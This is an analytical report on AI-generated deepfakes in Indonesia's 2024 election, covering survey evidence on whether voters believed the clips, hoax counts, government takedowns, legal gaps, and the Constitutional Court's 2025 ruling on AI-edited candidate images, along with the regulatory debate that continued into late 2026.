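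Fulcrum reports that 14.5 percent of respondents believed the speech in the Suharto video, which Muhtadi and Wihardja do not analyse, was authentic. Some may not have known that Suharto was dead, and others may have misunderstood the question or answered carelessly. If so, similar mistakes probably account for part of the 17.6 percent who believed the Paloh clip. There is no comparable figure for Jokowi's Mandarin speech.

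### Did voters believe what suited them?

Muhtadi and Wihardja were mainly interested in selective belief, the tendency to accept or reject a claim according to which candidate it helps or harms. In both waves, respondents rated how likely they were to vote for each pair, from 0 to 10. In November the averages were 6.79 for Prabowo, 5.61 for Ganjar and 5.39 for Anies. The researchers used logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to test whether the November scores predicted belief in the clips in February, controlling for gender, age, income, education and religion.

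The results are odds ratios. The odds of believing a clip are the number of people who believe it divided by the number who don't. If 25 of every 100 voters who gave Anies a score of 0 believed a clip that embarrasses him, their odds would be 25 divided by 75, or 0.333. An odds ratio of 0.9 would mean that each extra point of support for Anies multiplies those odds by 0.9. The odds would then be 0.3 among voters who gave him 1, so about 23 percent of them would believe the clip, and 0.116 among those who gave him 10, so about 10 percent would. A ratio of 1 would mean that support for Anies made no difference, and a ratio above 1 would mean that his supporters were more likely to believe the clip.

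In the real data, the more inclined people were to vote for Anies, the less likely they were to believe that Paloh had scolded him, a result significant at the usual 95 percent level. People likely to vote for Anies or Ganjar were also less inclined to believe that Prabowo's Arabic speech was real, but this result was significant only at the 85 percent level. If there were no real link, chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in seven. The link was also no longer significant when the researchers accounted for whether people used TikTok for election news.

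Likely Prabowo voters were no more or less inclined than others to believe the Arabic speech, although it flattered their candidate. The evidence that people reject unwelcome clips is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fall for welcome ones. People who had finished upper secondary school or university were less likely to believe either clip than those who had not completed primary school.

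There was less evidence that people's loyalties affected which clips they came across. The only significant result was that likely Ganjar voters were less likely to have come across the Arabic clip. Muhtadi and Wihardja suggest that these voters, who tend to be more pluralist, get their information from different circles than the Muslim voters the clip was aimed at.

Using scores from November guards against reverse causation, in which believing a clip changes someone's voting intention. This works for the Paloh clip, which did not appear until January. It works less well for the Arabic speech, which was already circulating when Kominfo labelled it a hoax eight days before the first interviews, and could by then have made some viewers more favourable to Prabowo.

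When Muhtadi and Wihardja used the February scores instead, the pattern became stronger. Likely Prabowo voters were now more likely to have come across both clips and to believe the Arabic speech, while likely Anies voters were less likely to believe either clip. All of these results were significant at the 95 percent level. But people gave those scores and answered questions about the clips in the same wave of interviews, so this check can't show which came first.

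Voters' tendency to believe what suited their candidate was clearer for stories that had nothing to do with AI. 48 percent of respondents had heard that nepotism influenced the court ruling that let Gibran run, and 31 percent believed it. Likely Anies voters were more inclined to believe it, and likely Prabowo voters were less inclined. Likely Ganjar voters tended to reject a false story that the Indonesian Communist Party had been preparing him for the presidency.

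Muhtadi and Wihardja conclude that deepfakes could be as polarising as other disinformation, and suggest that the results for deepfakes were weaker because the technology was crude. The subject matter may explain the difference just as well, since an accusation of nepotism or communism gives partisans more to disagree about than a speech in Arabic.

None of this measures an effect on votes. A larger study from the same project, ISEAS's *Disinformation and Election Propaganda* (2025), looked at voters who were undecided or only weakly attached to a candidate. Believing prominent propaganda was linked to changes in their votes, but seeing more disinformation or propaganda was not enough to change them. The link could also run the other way, because voters who have turned against a candidate may be more willing to believe bad things about him. The study includes a chapter on deepfakes, *AI-Generated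 Deepfakes and Their Impacts on Voting Behaviours and Preferences*, but its published summary reports no separate effect for them.

### How common were AI fakes?

A week before the vote, three election watchers told Reuters they had not seen anyone use AI to spread false information at scale. Mafindo's co-founder thought disinformation in general was more limited than in 2019. The communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, had said in January that there were fewer election hoaxes than in 2019. From 28 November to 11 January, his ministry took down 51 items and published 175 clarifications, according to VOI's *Minister Of Communication And Information Claims Hoax Content Regarding The 2024 Election*.

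Mafindo's own counts, however, show about twice as many political hoaxes in 2023 as in 2019. Fajriansyah reports that it found 1,221 hoaxes in 2019, of which 52.7 percent (roughly 640) were political, and 2,330 in 2023, of which 55.5 percent (roughly 1,290) were. In May 2024 Septiaji said that the volume was higher in 2024 than in 2019, but that the 2019 hoaxes had done more to polarise society.

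Fact-checkers had also become much more active, so part of the increase may reflect better detection. CekFakta, a fact-checking coalition, debunked about 1,000 items in 2019, about 2,800 in 2020 (a year without a national election), and 3,523 in 2023. There were probably more hoaxes than in 2019, but they did less damage.

These totals don't separate AI fakes from the rest, much of which needed no AI. Sinar Daily reported that Febriani, a volunteer, checked a post claiming that the police had openly declared their support for Prabowo. The post's video turned out to be unrelated to the election. Other disinformation attacked the independence of the election organisers, according to Rumah Pemilu's *Disinformation Turbulence Ahead of the 2024 Elections*. Ika Ningtyas, who coordinates fact-checking at Tempo, told Rappler that disinformation and hate speech were still present in 2024 but that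 the candidates' image-building overshadowed them.

Observers told Chen that the Suharto video was one of dozens of deepfakes in official party campaigns, but Chen's other examples are mostly things like the *gemoy* cartoon and chatbots. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world and classed half as not deceptive.

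ISEAS's *Hybrid Seminar on Disinformation and Misinformation in Election Campaigns in Southeast Asia* (2024) reports that Jalli studied political disinformation in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines and found that AI-related falsehoods were emerging but not yet dominant. In ANTARA's *Govt urges digital platforms to provide feature to detect AI content* (2025), Septiaji warned that the use of deepfakes for online fraud and political persuasion was growing rapidly, but he gave no count.

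The closest thing to a later count is *2025 is Indonesia's year of AI-ing dangerously*, for which Desyana and Nasution (2025) collected public reports of alleged harm from AI. They recorded one incident involving generative AI in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. These figures cover every kind of harm, including fake sexual images and gambling advertisements, and exclude incidents that weren't publicly reported. In one case, police arrested a conman who had used deepfakes of Prabowo, by then president, to advertise fake government aid.

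## How did the authorities respond, and what came of the debate on regulation?

In June 2023, eight months before the vote, the KPU declined to regulate AI, saying the technology was beyond its remit and that campaigns could use it as long as they obeyed existing laws (Suhenda, 2023, *KPU won’t regulate AI campaigning, leaving voters to tell between facts, lies*).

This position has some merit, because the KPU writes its rules under the Election Law, and adding its own bans would invite a legal challenge. But the law lets candidates campaign on their "self-image" without defining the term, so the KPU had some room to specify what counted as an acceptable portrait. The Constitutional Court specified this almost eleven months after the election.

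### Takedowns and an ethics circular

Usman Kansong, a director general at Kominfo, the communications ministry, described how it dealt with harmful online content to Yuniar A. for *Indonesian government encourages ethical AI to tackle deepfakes*. Since 2018 the ministry had run AIS, a web crawler that used AI to find hate speech, pornography, fake news and threats. Officials then ordered the content provider to remove the material within 48 hours. They also acted on reports from the public, and before the election they met the social media companies to ask them to be extra vigilant.

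Usman said the ministry had no specific technology for identifying deepfakes. He said the people in Indonesian deepfakes usually talked about things that were out of character for them.

The ministry counted 3,235 election hoaxes on social media and search engines from 17 July 2023 onwards and had 1,971 taken down, about 61 percent. The minister gave a figure of only 51 takedowns for the first six weeks of the campaign. The two counts may measure different things, and the larger one could include every copy of a post. Neither shows how many of the hoaxes involved AI.

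Even a 48-hour deadline could be too slow. A deepfake posted at the start of the three-day quiet period before the vote could have stayed up for most of it, even if the platform met the deadline.

In December 2023 the minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, issued a circular on the ethics of AI. It set out three broad principles:

- AI should support human activities, especially creativity and problem-solving.
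- Its use must protect privacy and data, so that nobody is harmed.
- There should be supervision to prevent misuse by the government, technology providers and users.

The circular was advisory. Usman spoke of "encouraging" companies to follow it and gave watermarks as an example of good practice, naming Google, Adobe and Intel. It was addressed to public and private businesses, which made it poorly suited to reaching political campaigns. Its principles did not mention impersonating politicians, living or dead.

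### Why existing law did not reach the clips

The Suharto video, which Erwin Aksa of Golkar had posted openly, did not clearly break any rule. It did not insult or threaten anyone, or set groups against each other. The Election Law forbids campaigns to use the symbols or attributes of people who are not standing. That rule is more naturally read as covering things like flags and logos, though a lawyer might have argued that it also covers a dead president's face.

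The law on hoaxes was also poorly suited to the case. Yuniar A. explains that edited content counted as a hoax if its maker intended to spread false news. Aksa had disclosed the use of AI, which makes that intention hard to prove. Prosecution also required someone to report a crime or a loss, and it is not obvious who had suffered a loss.

The fake audio of Surya Paloh scolding Anies could plausibly count as a criminal insult to a candidate, but nobody knew who had made it. Even if the police had identified the maker, they would have had to show a link to a campaign, and a rival who benefited from the clip could deny involvement.

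Vote-buyers already kept candidates at a distance by having outsiders hand out the money, so that the legal risk never reached the candidate if someone caught them. The lawyer Gugum Ridho Putra described this tactic in a petition to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia, reproduced in the court's *Putusan Nomor 166/PUU-XXI/2023*. Distributing a smear this way is even easier, because an anonymous account hides its owner and the clip costs almost nothing to copy.

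The AI-generated children in the Prabowo-Gibran commercial exposed a different kind of gap in the law. Article 280 forbids campaign organisers and teams to involve citizens without the right to vote, which includes nearly all children. A generated child is not a citizen, so the campaign's claim that it had complied is plausible on a literal reading. The commercial was also consistent with the ban's purpose if that is to protect real children from being used by politicians. But the ban may instead be meant to stop campaigns from using children's appeal to win support, in which case AI offers an easy way around it.

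### Gugum's petition

Gugum, who later criticised the Suharto video, filed his case on 27 November 2023, the day before the campaign began. The court received his revised petition on 3 January 2024, four days before Aksa posted the video, so the video can't have prompted the case. He was mainly thinking of billboards, banners, posters and stickers.

AI was only one of Gugum's three complaints. He also wanted to bar the president and other officials from campaigning for their relatives, which would have affected Jokowi and Gibran, and to extend the ban on vote-buying to people outside the campaigns. He sued as a voter and argued that an overly polished picture of a candidate violates citizens' constitutional right to obtain information and the constitution's requirement that elections be honest.

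Gugum's argument drew on the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who wrote about images that replace the reality they supposedly represent. Gugum argued that a voter who believes a manufactured image of a candidate is choosing someone who doesn't exist.

As evidence, he cited experiments that Shawn Rosenberg and Patrick McCafferty published in 1987. In the first, people judged the same candidate's fitness for office differently depending on the camera angle and expression in the photograph. In the second, 104 students in California looked at candidates' photographs in the last week of the 1984 US election campaign, and the choice of photograph significantly affected whom they preferred. A third study found similar results among people outside the university.

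These experiments support Gugum's claim that pictures influence votes, but they only weakly support a rule about AI. The researchers got their results by choosing among photographs, decades before image generators existed. A candidate could presumably get the same benefit by using a good photographer, which Gugum did not ask the court to prohibit.

Gugum accepted that his proposal would limit candidates' freedom of expression, but he thought this was justified because candidates campaign to win other people's votes, so voters' rights are also at stake. He offered the court a milder option as well: campaigns could keep manipulated material if they labelled it clearly.

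The court heard his two expert witnesses on 22 February 2024, eight days after the election.

### The ruling of 2 January 2025

The court granted part of the petition. It left the phrase "self-image" in the Election Law but ruled that, for photos and pictures, the phrase is constitutional only if it means they must be "original and most recent" and not "excessively edited/manipulated" with the help of AI (Constitutional Court of Indonesia, *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023*, 2025, in English). This is much narrower than what Gugum had asked for.

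| | Gugum's request | The court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Ballot numbers, pictures, voices, and pictures combined with voices | Photos and pictures only |
| Manipulation | Any, whether digital or by AI | "Excessive" manipulation with AI |
| Age of the picture | Most recent | Most recent |
| Can a label make it acceptable? | Yes | No such option |

The judges reasoned that some candidates had displayed pictures that no longer matched their real appearance, and that such pictures could lead people to vote against their true preferences. Using a marketing term, they wrote that excessive editing could raise a candidate's "brand equity", for example by making voters more favourable and loyal. They concluded that such editing harms individual voters and the quality of democracy.

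It is hard to say how often any of this happens, but the court argues that a misleading portrait of a candidate violates voters' constitutional right to truthful information even if it doesn't change anyone's vote.

The court declined to add Gugum's proposal, which included the labelling duty, to the article on campaign material. The judges said this would create a new norm, and that lawmakers could consider the matter when they revised the Election Law. The court's own report, *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'* (2025), describes the same limit. The judges' reasoning is a little strained, because the court had just added several conditions to a two-word phrase. Still, a labelling duty would need details that a court is badly placed to supply, such as how large the label must be, who checks it and what happens if it is missing.

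The judges rejected the rest of the petition, including the proposed ban on officials campaigning for relatives. They said such a ban would restrict officials' political rights and that tracing family ties to the third degree would be difficult.

One problem with the part of the challenge that succeeded is the word "excessively", which the summary does not define. The judges insisted that election organisers interpret "self-image" consistently, but gave them a test on which two reasonable officials could easily disagree.

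The other is enforcement. The court changed a definition at the front of the Election Law and said that other articles affected by the change must conform to it, but it did not add manipulated pictures to the list of banned conduct or attach a penalty. Bawaslu could presumably treat a breach as an administrative violation and pass it to the KPU, but the KPU would need a clearer rule to apply. The judges obviously intended candidates to display original pictures, since they wrote of requiring it, but one could argue from the literal wording that a manipulated portrait is no longer "self-image" and that displaying it is therefore no longer campaigning.

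### What would the ruling have changed in 2024?

The court's summary does not apply the new reading to any particular picture or clip, so the following is interpretation.

Light retouching, such as removing a pimple, would probably be allowed, but using AI to take twenty years off a candidate's face would probably be excessive. If a designer made the same change by hand, the second half of the test would not apply, though the picture might still fail to be "original". A candidate could also break the rule by using an unedited, flattering photograph from a decade ago.

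The *gemoy* cartoon of Prabowo is a harder case. The Indonesian word *gambar*, which the official translation renders as "image", can mean a drawing as well as a photograph. Where artists started from a photograph, they drastically changed the face of a man in his seventies. The cartoon therefore looks unlawful on the plain wording. But the judges were worried about voters receiving false information, and few people would have thought the cartoon showed what Prabowo really looked like, so the KPU could reasonably exempt obvious cartoons. Otherwise, it would have to decide whether a hand-drawn cartoon counts as an "original" picture.

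The ruling concerns pictures of election participants, so it would almost certainly not have covered the video of Suharto, who was not one. Golkar was a participant, but officials would have been very unlikely to treat a dead president's face as the party's self-image.

The ruling also does not apply to the Paloh clip, because the deception was in the sound. Gugum had asked the court to cover voices, but it did not. The clip's maker was also not using a candidate's self-image to win support for him.

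The ruling therefore mainly affects open campaign imagery, which deceived few people, and has little effect on the anonymous fakes that worried people most. This is partly because Gugum chose to challenge the term "self-image". The term is about how candidates present themselves, so it was never a promising basis for a rule against fakes that strangers make of them.

A less noticed part of the decision may be more useful against smears. The judges refused to extend the vote-buying ban to "other parties", saying this was unnecessary because an earlier ruling, Decision 59/PUU-XXII/2024, had already widened "campaign organisers" to include any person. Article 280 uses the same term in its ban on insulting candidates. If the wider meaning applies there too, Bawaslu would still have to identify the maker of a clip like the Paloh one, but would no longer need to connect that person to a campaign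 team.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The January 2025 ruling appears to be the only binding rule in Indonesia written specifically for AI in election campaigns. Bawaslu's chairman, Rahmat Bagja, told reporters on 30 November 2026 that there were no rules yet on the use of AI (Habibie, 2026, *Bukan Sekadar Medsos, Bawaslu Bidik AI dan Ekosistem Digital untuk Pemilu 2029*). His statement overlooks the ruling, but it suggests that nobody has turned it into detailed regulations. Bagja wanted the rules written first, then a plan for handling violations, with the work to be done in 2027.

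In late July 2026, the KPU was still waiting for lawmakers to start discussing the new Election Law and was working on its own technical management in the meantime (Utama, 2026, *RUU Pemilu Belum Dibahas, KPU Fokus Benahi Manajerial Teknis Penyelenggaraan*). The revision formally started at the end of September, when the House commission responsible for elections set up a working committee (Al Fiqri, 2026, *Komisi II DPR Resmi Bentuk Panja RUU Pemilu*).

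Republika's *Panja RUU Pemilu Soroti Intervensi AI dalam Pemilu* (2026) reported on 5 October that the committee's members had agreed to include information technology and AI among their strategic issues. Anugrahadi's *Panja RUU Pemilu Bahas 10 Isu Strategis, Termasuk Penggunaan AI* (2026) puts the number of these issues at ten. Including AI on the list does not yet create a rule, and the members have nine other issues to consider.

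Ahmad Doli Kurnia, a commission member from Golkar, the party behind the Suharto video, said the draft and its supporting academic paper should be ready by the end of December 2026. The full House must then adopt the draft as its own bill and send it to the president. The target for passing the law is the end of March 2027 at the latest, according to Utama (2026), in *Komisi II DPR*. Three months is a short time to pass a law that decides how House members compete for their seats, but even a year's delay would leave time to write campaign rules before the 2029 election.

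A general AI law is further off. Putra (2026) reported on 17 November 2026, in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, that another House commission had proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme. The commission's deputy chairman, Dave Laksono, said Indonesia had no such law and was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore. The chairman of the House's legislation body replied that the bill could join the short-term list only if its academic paper was ready, and would otherwise have to go on the medium-term list. The commission was also still working on bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting.

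CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026) reported in July that the government was working on a presidential regulation, a national AI roadmap and ethics rules. *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (Wicaksono, 2026) reported that the roadmap and ethics rules were still in preparation on 20 October. These measures concern AI development in general. They might eventually affect the companies that supply campaign tools, but they are unlikely to determine what a candidate may put on a billboard.

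Meanwhile, Bawaslu has been preparing under its existing powers. Wisesa (2026) reported in *Pemilu 2029 Rawan Deepfake, Bawaslu Bekali Jajaran Pengawasan AI* that the agency was training its staff in September 2026 to understand AI and deepfakes, and that Bawaslu member Lolly Suhenty said supervisors needed clear regulation.

Bawaslu has also redesigned its Election Vulnerability Index, which maps where trouble is likely. The 2024 version had four dimensions, while the version for 2029 has six, with 42 indicators. Bawaslu consulted 35 experts on the new version. The added dimensions cover how ready supervisors are to respond and what information reaches voters, including disinformation, hate speech and incitement. Habibie reports that Bawaslu plans to start processing the data in 2027. Bawaslu could use the index to decide where to send its newly trained staff, but they will still need a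 rule to enforce when they find a deepfake.
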